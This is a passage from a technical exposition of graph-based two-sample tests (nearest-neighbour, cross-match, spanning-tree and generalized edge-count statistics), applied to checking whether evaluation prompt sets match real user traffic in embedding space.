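Under shuffled labels, by contrast, the complete graph's count never varies, as the previous section noted. At very large k, the result for unequal samples therefore depends on variation in the sample sizes, which a permutation test keeps fixed, so the result gives no reason to choose a huge k. For shuffled labels, Liu and Chen (2020), in *A Fast and Efficient Change-point Detection Framework*, prove a normal limit when k grows more slowly than the fourth root of N and the arrows do not concentrate too heavily on a few points. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (2025) proves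 a normal limit for the directed graph whenever k grows more slowly than N, and suggests using it when shuffling would take too long. With k at 5 or 10 and a few thousand prompts, shuffling is fast, so a developer does not need to rely on any of these theorems.

### ASK-NN: one sample as the reference

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, a preprint dated July 2026, use only part of Schilling's count. They call one sample the reference and the other the query, and count the arrows that both start and end at reference points. If the reference sample has n₁ of the N pooled points, the mean under shuffled labels is

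k·n₁(n₁ − 1)/(N − 1)

and the test rejects when the count is large. With 1,000 points in each sample and k = 1, the mean is 499.7.

*A Test for Equality of Distributions in High Dimensions* (2010) counted the same arrows before the test had its current name, and treated them as independent draws, which gives the count a binomial distribution. The exact variance that Zakharov and colleagues derive is larger when some points are the nearest neighbours of many others. Suppose that the samples are of equal size, k = 1, the number of arrows arriving at a point has a variance of 5, and mutual neighbours are rare. The variance of the count is then about three times the binomial value, and a test that used the binomial at level 0.05 would reject about 17% of the time when the distributions are equal.

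Let f now be the density of the reference sample, g that of the query sample and τ = n₁/N. Divided by kN, the count converges to

∫ τ²f²/(τf + (1 − τ)g) = τ − τ(1 − τ)∫ fg/(τf + (1 − τ)g)

which is smallest, at τ², only when the distributions coincide. The right-hand side contains the same integral as the limits for the tree and for Schilling's test. With very large samples in a fixed dimension, then, looking from the reference side shows the same difference as looking from both sides, and any advantage of ASK-NN has to come from finite samples or high dimension.

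In simulations, Zakharov and colleagues drew 250 points from each of two normal distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions. When the means differed, Hotelling's test and a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (a distance computed from average similarities within and between samples) had the most power. When the spreads differed, ASK-NN had the most power and Henze's symmetric test had almost none.

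But the simulations only made the query sample wider than the reference. In high dimensions, points from the narrower distribution tend to be the nearest neighbours of points from both. A narrow reference sample therefore has more internal arrows than expected, and the test rejects. A wide reference sample has fewer, so a test that rejects only when the count is large will miss the difference. This matters if a developer uses traffic as the reference, because an evaluation set written from a few templates is likely to be narrower than traffic.

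On real text, Zakharov and colleagues compared abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by GPT-4, both embedded with a multilingual encoder. ASK-NN seldom missed the difference at moderate sample sizes, but with its normal approximation the rate of false rejections could depart from the intended 5%. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, brought the rate back close to 5% with little loss of power. The permutation test was therefore more reliable than the normal approximation, even for whole texts with one embedding each.

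The other application was hallucination detection, where the two samples are a model's internal states for the tokens of a prompt and of its response. Across three datasets and two models, ASK-NN scored between 0.54 and 0.78 at separating hallucinated responses from faithful ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The symmetric test always scored within 0.03 of ASK-NN. Neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent, so these scores are weak evidence of how the test would behave on independent prompts.

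Neither experiment compared evaluation prompts with traffic. Using ASK-NN this way, with traffic as the reference, would require assuming that the logged prompts are independent draws from the traffic distribution and that the differences of interest give traffic prompts more traffic neighbours than chance would. The second assumption fails in the case above, where the evaluation set is narrow.

### The cross-match test

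In *An exact distribution-free test comparing two multivariate distributions based on adjacency*, Rosenbaum (2005) used matched pairs instead of nearest neighbours. The analyst divides the N pooled prompts into N/2 pairs so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then counts the mixed pairs, which contain one prompt from each sample. Few mixed pairs are evidence of a difference between the samples. If N is odd, the analyst adds an imaginary prompt at distance zero from all the others and discards whichever prompt it is paired with.

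Let a₁ be the number of mixed pairs, a₂ the number of pairs with two test prompts and a₀ the number with two traffic prompts. If the distributions are equal,

P(a₁ mixed pairs) = 2^a₁ × (N/2)! / [C(N, m) × a₀! a₁! a₂!]

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose which m prompts are labelled "test". The factorials count the ways to decide which pairs are of which kind, and the power of 2 appears because either member of a mixed pair may be the test prompt. The sample sizes fix the rest: a₂ = (m − a₁)/2 and a₀ = (n − a₁)/2.

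Two samples of eight prompts each give eight pairs and C(16, 8) = 12,870 labellings. The number of mixed pairs must be even, because the prompts in each sample that are outside the mixed pairs must pair among themselves.

| Mixed pairs | Labellings | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2,240 | 0.174 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 6,720 | 0.522 | 0.702 |
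| 6 | 3,584 | 0.278 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.020 | 1.000 |

At level 0.05 the test can reject only when there are no mixed pairs, so its actual level is about 0.005. Chance produces two or fewer mixed pairs out of eight 18% of the time, so two mixed pairs are weak evidence of separation.

The table applies to any 16 prompts, in any language, with any encoder. Every pairing of 16 prompts has the same shape, eight separate edges, so the number of labellings that give two mixed pairs is always 2,240. The tree test lacks this property because the shape of a spanning tree depends on the data. The cross-match test needs neither shuffling nor a large-sample theorem, though it still requires exchangeable prompts. Heller's R function *crossmatchtest* provides the exact p-value only for fewer than 340 observations, but this is a limit of the program, and using logarithms of factorials makes the formula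 usable for much larger samples. Rosenbaum also proves a normal approximation, with mean mn/(N − 1) and variance 2m(m − 1)n(n − 1)/((N − 3)(N − 1)²).

Identical prompts can also be a problem for matching, because the algorithm may pair them according to their order in the input file. If the file lists all the evaluation prompts first, copies of the same prompt could pair mostly within their own sample and produce a false alarm. Rosenbaum's argument assumes that the input order is random.

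### The price of using so few edges

A pairing has half as many edges as a tree. The table below shows how this affects the hospital example with 1,000 prompts from each source. It uses the large-sample limits and, for the neighbour test, Schilling's variance.

| Test | Edges | Between-sample edges if equal | Expected in the hospital example | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-match | 1,000 | 500 | 413 | 5.5 |
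| Minimum spanning tree | 1,999 | 1,000 | 825 | 7.8 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 6,000 | 3,002 | 2,476 | 10 |

All three tests detect this difference easily. For a smaller difference, the cross-match test needs about twice as many prompts as the tree test to reach the same number of standard deviations.

Rosenbaum's simulations with one-dimensional data show a similar weakness. With 50 points in each sample and means half a standard deviation apart, the cross-match test had a power of 0.08, compared with 0.51 for the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The ranking reversed when one distribution was normal and the other had the same mean and variance but consisted of five tight clumps, with the cross-match test reaching a power of 0.98 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test 0.16. Evaluation prompts generated from a few templates are closer to the second case.

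A test that uses fewer edges can still give a stronger result. Rosenbaum compared measurements of brain activity from nine patients and nine healthy people and found one mixed pair, which gave a p-value of 0.026. On the same distances, the tree test's statistic was 1.48 standard deviations below its mean, a p-value of about 0.07.

Giving each prompt only one partner also helps when the samples differ in spread. Sarkar, Biswas and Ghosh (2018), in *On high-dimensional modifications of some graph-based two-sample tests*, simulated 20 points from each of two normal distributions in 250 dimensions. As one distribution became narrower, the power of the nearest-neighbour and tree tests fell to zero, while the cross-match test kept its power. Points from the wider sample would all be closest to points from the narrower one, but the cross-match test pairs the narrower sample's points with each other,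 so the wider sample's points have to be paired together too.

Rosenbaum showed that the cross-match test is consistent for distributions with finitely many values, and *On the Consistency of the Crossmatch Test* (Arias-Castro and Pelletier, 2015) extended this to all pairs of distributions that have densities. An analyst who wants more edges can repeat the pairing k times without reusing a pair. Every prompt then has exactly k edges, so the mean and variance of the combined count still do not depend on the data. The exact formula no longer applies, but Athreya and colleagues prove a normal limit for the combined count under the same conditions on k as for nearest neighbours.

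### Computing cost for a million prompts

Suppose a developer pools a million prompts, embeds them in 400 dimensions and wants five neighbours for each. The table gives the order of magnitude of the number of operations, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Order of work | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact neighbours, or a spanning tree | dN² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Approximate neighbours | dN(log N + k log d) | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
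| Optimal pairing | N³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Greedy pairing | N^(3/2) log N | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The approximate figure comes from Liu and Chen, who use a kd-tree, which repeatedly splits the data along single coordinates, and search only the regions near each point. This figure is smaller than the exact one by a factor of about 16,000. The exact search is still feasible, because a graphics processor that sustained 10¹³ operations a second would compute the distances in 40 seconds, although selecting the neighbours and moving the data would add to that. Storing all the distances would take about two terabytes, but a neighbour search has to keep only the k smallest for each prompt. An optimal pairing is impractical because it would take over 30 years at a billion operations a second.

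Approximate neighbour search and greedy pairing both preserve the test's level. An approximate search sometimes returns the wrong neighbours, but the permutation test remains valid as long as the search ignores the labels, and Liu and Chen give exact means and variances for approximate graphs. In their simulations, the power was similar to that of a test based on several spanning trees. Greedy pairing, which repeatedly joins the two closest unpaired prompts, gives the same exact null distribution as optimal pairing, and Arias-Castro and Pelletier prove that the greedy version is consistent for distributions confined to a bounded region.

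The condition about labels is easy to break in practice. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) states it as a requirement that graph construction treat all pooled observations symmetrically. A developer whose traffic is already in a search index might look up each evaluation prompt there. Evaluation prompts would then have only traffic neighbours, and the p-value would be meaningless.

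*Trust The Typical* (2026), a paper on detecting inputs that do not resemble a reference set, objects that Schilling's test requires a new search of the whole pool for every new batch. A developer can avoid much of that work by storing each traffic prompt's k nearest traffic neighbours and their distances. A new evaluation set of 1,000 prompts then requires only the comparisons that involve those prompts. With a million logged prompts, that is about 10⁹ distances instead of 5 × 10¹¹.

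ASK-NN similarly reduces the computation needed for the count, but computing the p-value cancels most of the reduction. Its running time is of order n₁(k + Nd) instead of N(k + Nd), so with 1,000 evaluation prompts as the reference and a million from traffic, the count would take about a thousandth of the work. However, shuffling can turn any prompt into a reference prompt, so the analyst needs the neighbours of every prompt. The exact variance formula requires them too. If traffic is the reference, even the count takes almost as much work as before.

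A developer with a small evaluation set can also draw a random subsample of the traffic. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a version of Schilling's test that uses subsampling because the ordinary test performs poorly when one sample is much larger than the other. Comparing 1,000 evaluation prompts with 1,000 from traffic takes about two million distances, which a laptop can compute in seconds. However, about 90% of such subsamples would contain no examples of a kind of request that makes up one in ten thousand traffic prompts.

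## The generalized edge-count test and differences in spread

The tree test can miss a large difference when one distribution is more spread out than the other. Chen and Friedman drew 1,000 points from each of two normal distributions in 100 dimensions. The centres were one unit apart, and the standard deviation of each coordinate was 1 in the first distribution and 1.1 in the second. In a typical run, the minimum spanning tree had 979 between-sample edges, compared with the 1,000 expected if the distributions were equal. That is 0.9 standard deviations below the expected count, so the test did not reject. When the spreads were equal and the centres were still one unit apart, it rejected in most runs.

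Of the other 1,020 edges, 991 joined two points of the first sample and 29 joined two points of the second. If the distributions were equal, each count would be 499.5 on average.

An analyst who used this tree to certify that the two distributions are close would be badly wrong. The estimated Henze–Penrose divergence is 1 − 979/1,000 = 0.021, which would cap the total variation distance at √0.021, or 0.145. The true distance is at least 0.51, because about 77% of the first distribution but only 26% of the second lies within 10.5 units of the first centre.

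### Inner and outer shells

In 100 dimensions, almost all points from a normal distribution lie at nearly the same distance from its centre, because the squared distance is a sum of 100 independent terms whose fluctuations largely cancel. Here the typical distance is about 10 for the first sample and 11 for the second, so the samples form two thin shells, one inside the other.

Two points in the inner shell are typically 14.1 units apart, two in the outer shell 15.6, and an inner and an outer point 14.9, so points in both shells tend to have their nearest neighbours in the inner one. The edge counts confirm this. The 1,000 outer points had 2 × 29 + 979 = 1,037 edge ends in total, and every point in a tree has at least one. At least 963 of the outer points therefore had a single edge, and nearly all of those edges led inward.

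Henze and Penrose's consistency proof still holds, because in a large enough sample the outer points would have close neighbours in their own shell. To show how large that might be, Chen and Friedman estimate how many points fit on a sphere of radius 1 with every pair at least 1 apart, so that no point is closer to another than to the centre. Their estimates are about 10¹⁰ points in 30 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 65.

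These estimates are too high because the calculation ignores the gaps between the regions around the points. In 24 dimensions, the formula gives about 100 million, but the exact maximum is known to be 196,560. Randomly placed points come within distance 1 of each other in even smaller samples. In 100 dimensions, two random points on the sphere have about one chance in 20 million of being that close, so a typical point would have a neighbour within distance 1 in a sample of about 20 million. No evaluation set is that large, but a big provider's logs could be.

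### Counting the two kinds of within-sample edge separately

Chen and Friedman's remedy, the generalized edge-count test, keeps the graph and changes the count. Let R₁ be the number of edges that join two evaluation prompts and R₂ the number that join two traffic prompts. As before, there are m evaluation prompts and n traffic prompts, N in all, and C is the number of pairs of edges that share a point. Write |G| for the number of edges in the graph. Over all shuffles of the labels, the means are

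μ₁ = |G| m(m − 1)/(N(N − 1))

μ₂ = |G| n(n − 1)/(N(N − 1))

and the variances and covariance are

Var(R₁) = μ₁(1 − μ₁) + 2C × m(m − 1)(m − 2)/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)) + (|G|(|G| − 1) − 2C) × m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3))

Cov(R₁, R₂) = (|G|(|G| − 1) − 2C) × m(m − 1)n(n − 1)/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)) − μ₁μ₂

with Var(R₂) the same as Var(R₁) after swapping m and n. The formulas come from counting pairs of edges. Two edges that share a point involve three prompts, so both join evaluation prompts only if all three have that label. Two separate edges involve four prompts. The covariance has no term for edges that share a point, because the shared prompt cannot belong to both samples.

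If Σ is the matrix of these variances and covariances, the test statistic is

S = (R₁ − μ₁, R₂ − μ₂) Σ⁻¹ (R₁ − μ₁, R₂ − μ₂)ᵀ

S is the squared distance of the two counts from their means, scaled to account for their variances and correlation. The test rejects when S is large, whether each count is above or below its mean. For large samples, S under shuffled labels approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The p-value is then e^(−S/2), and the test rejects at level 0.05 when S exceeds 5.99.

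Chen and Friedman compared these p-values with those from 10,000 shuffles and found them accurate, though slightly conservative, for samples in the hundreds. Their proof of the limiting distribution requires that no prompt has very many edges. *Limiting distributions of graph-based test statistics on sparse and dense graphs* shows that a graph built from five trees badly violates this requirement on 500-dimensional data, and proves the same limit under weaker conditions.

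The test's power depends on the matrix Σ. Chen and Friedman also tried adding the absolute deviations of the two counts. With 100 points in each sample, 100 dimensions and centres two units apart, this sum rejected the null hypothesis in 20 of 100 trials, while S rejected it in 71. When some points have many edges, chance moves the two counts in opposite directions much more than it moves them together. S uses Σ to account for this, so a modest rise in both counts can still be significant.

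The next table gives the number of rejections in 100 trials at level 0.05, with 50 points in each sample and five trees. "Ratio" means the ratio of the two standard deviations.

| Difference | Dimensions | Between-sample count | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres 0.6 apart | 2 | 40 | 24 |
| Centres 0.8 apart | 10 | 47 | 34 |
| Centres 1.4 apart | 50 | 73 | 59 |
| Centres 2.0 apart | 90 | 92 | 83 |
| Ratio 1.4 | 2 | 41 | 56 |
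| Ratio 1.25 | 5 | 24 | 64 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 10 | 28 | 78 |
| Ratio 1.15 | 20 | 18 | 80 |

S loses some power when only the centres differ, because it also tests for deviations that a difference in centres doesn't cause. When the spreads differ, it gains much more power than it loses in the first case, even in five dimensions.

### Splitting S into two parts

Chu and Chen (2017), in *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Change-Point Detection for Multivariate and Non-Euclidean Data*, use S to find the moment at which a sequence of observations changes its distribution. They prove that S is the sum of two squares,

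S = Z_w² + Z_d²

where Z_w and Z_d are standardised versions of a weighted sum and a difference:

R_w = ((n − 1)R₁ + (m − 1)R₂)/(N − 2)

R_d = R₁ − R₂

Under shuffled labels the two parts are uncorrelated, and for large samples they are nearly independent.

Summing the number of edges at each evaluation prompt counts every edge within that sample twice and every between-sample edge once. The same holds for traffic, so R_d is half the difference between the two sums. A large Z_d means that one sample contains more than its share of the well-connected points, as the inner shell does. In the cross-match pairing, every prompt has exactly one edge, so R_d is constant and this part of the test is unavailable.

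In the example with 991 and 29 edges, R_d is 962. For equal samples, the variance of R_d is about N/4 times the variance of the number of edges per point. If the latter variance had the high-dimensional limit of 1.19 given earlier, 962 would be about 39 standard deviations. Even if well-connected points raised it to 100, 962 would still be 4.3 standard deviations, and the p-value would be about 0.0001.

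A difference in centres mostly affects Z_w. In the study of nearest-neighbour tests from the previous section, Chen simulated 100 points from each of two normal distributions in 100 dimensions and joined each point to its nearest neighbour. With centres two units apart, Z_w averaged 2.65 and Z_d 0.03. With equal centres and standard deviations of 1 and 1.08, Z_w averaged 0.23 and Z_d 3.86. The test based on S rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions in 66% of the trials with different centres and 97% of those with different standard deviations.

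Symmetry keeps Z_d near zero when only the centres differ. Reflecting all the points through the midpoint between the centres swaps the two normal distributions and leaves every distance unchanged. With samples of equal size, R₁ and R₂ therefore have the same distribution, and their expected difference is zero.

In low dimensions, a difference in spread also appears in Z_w. For samples of equal size in a fixed dimension, the shares of edges within the two samples converge to (1/2)∫f²/(f + g) and (1/2)∫g²/(f + g). These limits are equal, because their difference is (1/2)∫(f − g) and both densities integrate to 1. In the hospital example, with 1,000 prompts from each source, the tree would have about 587 edges within each sample instead of 499.5, so Z_w would be large and Z_d close to zero. An analyst rarely knows in advance whether embeddings will behave like low- or high-dimensional data,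 which is a reason to use both Z_w and Z_d.

Chu and Chen also propose a max-type test, which uses the larger of Z_w and |Z_d|. If the two parts are independent and normal, the test rejects at level 0.05 when either Z_w or |Z_d| exceeds about 2.12. Its power is similar to that of S, and it shows directly which part caused the rejection. The sign of Z_d then indicates which sample is narrower. Stolte and colleagues describe a version with a tuning constant that controls the weighted part's influence.

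Tests that do not use graphs can have the same weakness as the between-sample count. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, explains that maximum mean discrepancy adds the average similarities within the two samples when the samples are the same size. In high dimensions, a difference in spread can raise one average and lower the other, so the changes offset each other. Chen simulated 100 points from each of two normal distributions whose standard deviations differed by a factor of 1 + 1/√d, where d is the dimension. S detected the difference almost every time, even in 30,000 dimensions, while the power of maximum mean discrepancy and of the between-sample count fell substantially as the dimension grew.

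### Small evaluation sets and large traffic samples

A benchmark of a few hundred prompts is usually compared with a much larger sample of traffic. The between-sample count can lose power as the traffic sample grows, even though more data should make a difference easier to detect. Chen, Chen and Su (2016), in *A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, drew 50 points from each of two normal distributions in 50 dimensions, with centres 1.3 units apart, and then doubled the size of one sample. Power fell for every number of trees from 2 to 15. With five trees, the extra points moved the count further below its mean, but they also increased its standard deviation by a factor of 1.85, while the larger pool alone would explain a factor of only 1.22.

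The two parts of S show where the extra variation comes from. For samples of any size,

R − E(R) = −2(R_w − E(R_w)) + ((n − m)/(N − 2)) × (R_d − E(R_d))

With equal sample sizes, the last term is zero, so testing for few between-sample edges is the same as testing for a large Z_w. With unequal sizes, the last term adds the random variation in R_d to the count. For example, with 1,000 evaluation prompts, 9,000 traffic prompts and one tree, the first term has a standard deviation of about 18. If the number of edges at a point has a variance of 10, the whole count has a standard deviation of about 78, so a signal in R_w has to be detected against about four times as much noise.

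The weighted edge-count test avoids this by using Z_w alone and rejecting when it is large. When evaluation prompts are scarce, two of them are less likely to share an edge by chance, so an edge within the smaller sample gets the larger weight. (Stolte and colleagues print the two weights swapped.) Chen and colleagues prove that the weights in R_w give the smallest variance of any weighted average of R₁ and R₂. A nearly identical version had more power with samples of 50 and 100 points than the between-sample count had with two samples of 50, for every number of trees tested.

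The weighted edge-count test is designed to detect differences in centres. In high dimensions it can miss a difference in spread as completely as the between-sample edge count does, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect should prefer the generalized edge-count test, S, or the max-type test.

Very unequal sample sizes also make the normal approximation less reliable, because the theory assumes that neither sample's share of the pool shrinks towards zero. In a pool of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Chu and Chen found that Z_w was right-skewed when one sample was much smaller than the other. P-values from the normal approximation are then too small, and the test rejects too often. Computing the p-values by shuffling the labels instead corrects this.

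### A narrow benchmark inside broad traffic

Benchmark prompts written from a few templates, or for a single task, may resemble one another more than real prompts do. If they also lie near the middle of the traffic in embedding space, the benchmark forms the inner shell and the traffic forms the outer one.

The condition for this does not require normal distributions. Let V_b be the average squared distance of benchmark embeddings from their own centre, V_t the same quantity for traffic, and δ the distance between the centres. The average squared distance from a traffic prompt to a benchmark prompt is V_b + V_t + δ², and between two traffic prompts it is 2V_t. Traffic prompts are therefore closer on average to the benchmark than to each other when

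δ² < V_t − V_b

For embeddings of length 1, this means the average cosine similarity is higher between a traffic prompt and a benchmark prompt than between two traffic prompts. A developer can compute both averages in seconds.

When the condition holds in high dimensions, there tend to be too many edges within the benchmark and too few within traffic. If the benchmark is also the smaller sample, this raises the between-sample count, by the formula for R. The tree test rejects only when that count is low, so a narrower benchmark can appear to match traffic better.

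Chen and Friedman found this pattern in phone call data. The MIT Media Laboratory recorded calls among 87 people for about a year, and Chen and Friedman turned each day into a network showing who called whom. They compared 94 weekend days with 236 weekdays, using three trees and measuring the distance between two days by the number of links that differed.

| Edges | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
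| Between weekends and weekdays | 508 | 403.3 |
| Within weekends | 149 | 79.5 |
| Within weekdays | 330 | 504.2 |

The between-sample count is well above its mean, so the tree test gives no sign of a difference, but S rejects at level 0.05. The weighted test would also have missed the difference, because the weighted sum R_w is only 0.4 above its mean. Almost all the evidence comes from R_d, which is 243.7 above its mean. Weekend calls were probably more alike from one weekend to the next.

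A narrow benchmark is easier to detect when it is far from the centre of traffic, like the 40 versions of one jailbreak template in the earlier example, because it then lowers the between-sample count.

Text embeddings may also depart from the shell pattern. Traffic tends to fall into topics, and a question about tax may have another tax question as its nearest neighbour even when the average benchmark prompt is closer than the average traffic prompt. In that case the within-traffic count need not fall, and the between-sample count may detect the difference. R₁ and R₂ have to be computed from the actual graph because the two average similarities do not determine them.

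### Evaluation sets that match too well

Because S increases with deviations in any direction, the test can also reject when the two samples are more thoroughly mixed than expected by chance. On the six-prompt path from earlier, S is 3.33 both for the labelling XXXYYY, where the samples are completely separate, and for XYXYXY, where they alternate.

Chen and Small (2016), in *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies*, show that the generalized edge-count test, S, can reject far more often after matching, even though matching makes the groups more alike. In medicine and social science, researchers who cannot assign a treatment at random often choose untreated people who resemble the treated ones. Chen and Small simulated 100 treated and 300 untreated people with 30 characteristics each, all from the same distribution. S rejected in 4.3% of 1,000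 trials, close to the intended 5%. When they kept only the 100 untreated people who best matched the treated group, S rejected in 54.9% of trials because there were too few edges within each group.

Developers can create the same situation by paraphrasing logged prompts, or by choosing test prompts because they lie close to logged ones. Each test prompt then pairs with its source, which lowers both R₁ and R₂. The rejection is correct in the narrow sense that the two samples are not independent draws from one distribution, but it does not mean that the evaluation set represents traffic badly. Comparing the evaluation set with a fresh sample of traffic that developers did not use to build it removes the artificial pairing.

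Matching doesn't always have this effect. Chen and Friedman compared 429 students at two-year colleges with 429 closely matched students at four-year colleges. The between-sample count on the tree gave a p-value of 0.91, consistent with good mixing, and S gave 0.20.

Where no fresh sample is available, Chen and Small suggest two one-sided tests, CrossNN and CrossMST. For CrossNN, the analyst finds each prompt's nearest neighbour, then counts the evaluation prompts whose neighbour is another evaluation prompt and the traffic prompts whose neighbour is another traffic prompt. The analyst standardises each count using its mean and standard deviation under shuffled labels, and the test rejects when the larger standardised count is unusually high. CrossMST does the same with R₁ and R₂ from the spanning tree. Neither test rejects when both counts are low. A difference in centres raises both counts,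 and a difference in spread raises at least one.

The first CrossNN count is the count ASK-NN uses when k = 1 and the evaluation set is the reference. Taking the larger of the two counts means the analyst doesn't have to guess which sample is narrower.

For large samples, the two standardised counts approximately follow a joint normal distribution, so the p-value can be calculated without shuffling. With equal samples and one tree, their correlation is approximately (1 − v)/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the number of edges at a point. At v = 1.19 the correlation is −0.09, and CrossMST rejects at level 0.05 when the larger count is about 1.95 standard deviations above its mean. Chen and Small give formulas for samples of different sizes and for denser graphs. The max-type test protects similarly, because Z_w can lead to a rejection only when it is high.

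S is a better choice than CrossNN or CrossMST if the developer wants to know whether someone copied evaluation prompts from traffic. Near-copies produce low within-sample counts, which CrossNN and CrossMST do not detect because they are one-sided.

In another simulation by Chen and Small, treatment depended only on the squares of four characteristics. They matched people on those four characteristics and two others, but not on the squares. With Euclidean distance, CrossMST detected the remaining imbalance in 97 of 100 trials, CrossNN in 81 and the cross-match test in 50. When the matching had balanced everything that affected treatment, each test rejected balance in 4 to 6 trials.

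Chen and Small also applied the tests to a study of smoking and lead in the blood that matched each of 679 daily smokers with a non-smoker. Comparing the groups on age, sex, income, education and race one at a time showed no difference significant at the 0.05 level, but CrossNN gave a p-value of 0.00034 and CrossMST 0.00077. A regression then showed that age and education were combined differently in the two groups. An evaluation set could similarly match traffic in its share of each language and each task but contain, say, almost no coding requests in Portuguese.

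## How large a difference the tests can detect

A failure to reject means little unless the developer knows which differences the test would probably have caught. Statisticians summarise this with a detection threshold, the size of difference around which a test's power rises from near its level to near 1 when the total number of prompts, N, is large. If the data come from a known family, such as normal distributions with different means, a good test built for that family has a threshold of order N^(−1/2), so halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many prompts. Bhattacharya proves that the nearest-neighbour test has a threshold of order N^(−1/4) in up to eight dimensions, so halving the smallest difference it can detect takes sixteen times as many.

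### Where the fourth root comes from

The edge count estimates the Henze–Penrose divergence D, which depends on the squared difference between the two densities, so a small shift δ in the mean changes D in proportion to δ². For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction, D is about δ²/4. With samples of equal size and one spanning tree, the expected drop in between-sample edges is about D√N standard deviations, or δ²√N/4. As N grows, the drop in standard deviations stays constant only if δ shrinks like N^(−1/4).

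In one dimension, with 1,000 points in each sample, the tree test at level 0.05 detects a shift of 0.38 standard deviations half the time. The t-test, which compares the two means, detects a shift of 0.07 equally often. With 100,000 points in each sample, these shifts fall to 0.12 and 0.007. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the t-test ten times as sensitive, but the tree test only about three times as sensitive.

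Hotelling's test also had the most power when Bhattacharya simulated shifts in the mean with samples of 2,000 and 1,000. A developer who uses a graph-based test gives up this sensitivity but can detect differences other than a shift in the mean.

### Nine dimensions and more

In a finite sample, a prompt's nearest neighbours lie some distance away, where the densities have slightly different values. This has its own effect on the count. In *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, Kanekar approximates the expected shift in the count, in units proportional to its standard deviation, by

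−a√N δ² + b√N (k/N)^(2/d) δ

Here k is the number of neighbours, d is the dimension, and a and b depend on the distributions and how they differ. The first term is the loss of between-sample edges calculated above. The second term comes from the curvature of the density around each point. The slope has no net effect because the rise on one side of a point cancels the fall on the other. The effect of curvature is proportional to the squared distance to a neighbour, and that distance is of order (k/N)^(1/d).

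With k fixed, the first term becomes noticeable when δ is of order N^(−1/4), and the second when δ is of order N^(−1/2+2/d). These rates are equal at d = 8, and in higher dimensions the second term becomes noticeable at smaller differences. In those dimensions, if b is negative, the count falls and the smallest detectable difference shrinks to order N^(−1/2+2/d). If b is positive, the count rises, and a test that rejects only low counts has power near zero until δ reaches order N^(−2/d), where the first term begins to outweigh the second.

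For an encoder with 384 dimensions, N^(−2/d) is 0.96 with 2,000 prompts and 0.93 with two million, so collecting more traffic barely lowers the threshold in the unfavourable direction.

A difference in spread can raise or lower Bhattacharya's count, which includes only the arrows from the first sample to the second. Points in the narrower sample attract arrows from both samples, so the count falls if the second sample is wider and rises if it is narrower. In a ten-dimensional simulation with samples of 10,000 and 5,000, power rose quickly towards 1 as the second sample became wider. For a slightly narrower second sample, the theory predicts power below the test's level.

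This problem does not arise when two normal distributions differ only in their means. In that case b is zero, and the threshold is of order N^(−1/4) in any dimension. Chen also notes that the linear effect cancels if the samples are the same size and the count includes arrows in both directions.

### More neighbours and a two-sided test

Kanekar proposes rejecting when the count is either unusually low or unusually high, so the sign of b no longer matters. If k grows like N^γ, with γ below 1/4, the two-sided test has a threshold of order N^(−1/2+2(1−γ)/d) in high dimensions, which improves as γ increases. The threshold now changes from the fourth-root rate above dimension 8(1 − γ), rounded down, which is six or seven instead of eight.

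In simulations, Kanekar drew 12,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 25 dimensions and 8,000 from one whose variances differed in ten coordinates. When the second distribution was narrower overall, the one-sided test had power close to zero even for large differences, while the two-sided test had almost the same power as when the second distribution was wider. The power of the two-sided test generally increased as k rose from 2 to 100.

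The same simulations included the energy distance, which compares average distances between samples with average distances within them. It performed poorly, but Kanekar ran it on samples of only 600 and 400 to save computing time, so the comparison favours the graph-based approach. In another set of simulations, where all the coordinates were positively correlated in one distribution and independent in the other, the energy distance performed well and the one-sided graph test again failed.

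Kanekar also tried the tests on text, embedding posts with the MiniLM encoder and reducing the embeddings to 200 dimensions. One sample contained 500 baseball posts, and the other contained 500 posts from a mixture of baseball and hockey. The one-sided and two-sided tests had similar power, which rose with k, and the energy distance was competitive with them. The narrow-sample failure may therefore matter less when two topics occupy different regions of embedding space.

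The simulations suggest keeping k below about N/30, or 66 neighbours for 2,000 prompts. This limit is meant to keep the normal approximation accurate as well as to preserve power, so a developer who shuffles the labels instead of relying on that approximation can use a slightly larger k. Like S, the generalized edge-count statistic, the two-sided test can reject an evaluation set for matching traffic too closely.

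### When the dimension grows with the sample

These thresholds apply when the dimension stays fixed as N increases. In October 2026, Chen studied the case where the dimension grows in proportion to log N, for two normal samples of equal size and a graph with one neighbour per point. A shift in the mean must still be of order N^(−1/4) to be detected, and it shows up in Z_w, the part of S based on the weighted sum of the within-sample counts. A relative change in spread needs to be only about N^(−1/2)/d, apart from a factor that grows very slowly, and it shows up in Z_d, the part based on the difference between the two counts. In one dimension, a change in spread must be of order N^(−1/4) and shows up in Z_w.

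In a fixed dimension and a very large sample, a point and its nearest neighbour are in almost the same place. The rate is faster when the dimension grows with log N because the nearest neighbour then tends to lie closer to the centre than the point does. As a result, widening one distribution changes the two within-sample counts in opposite directions, by amounts proportional to the change in spread instead of its square. Chen also proves that no test can detect a change in spread much smaller than 1/√(Nd), so the graph test's rate is close to the best possible.

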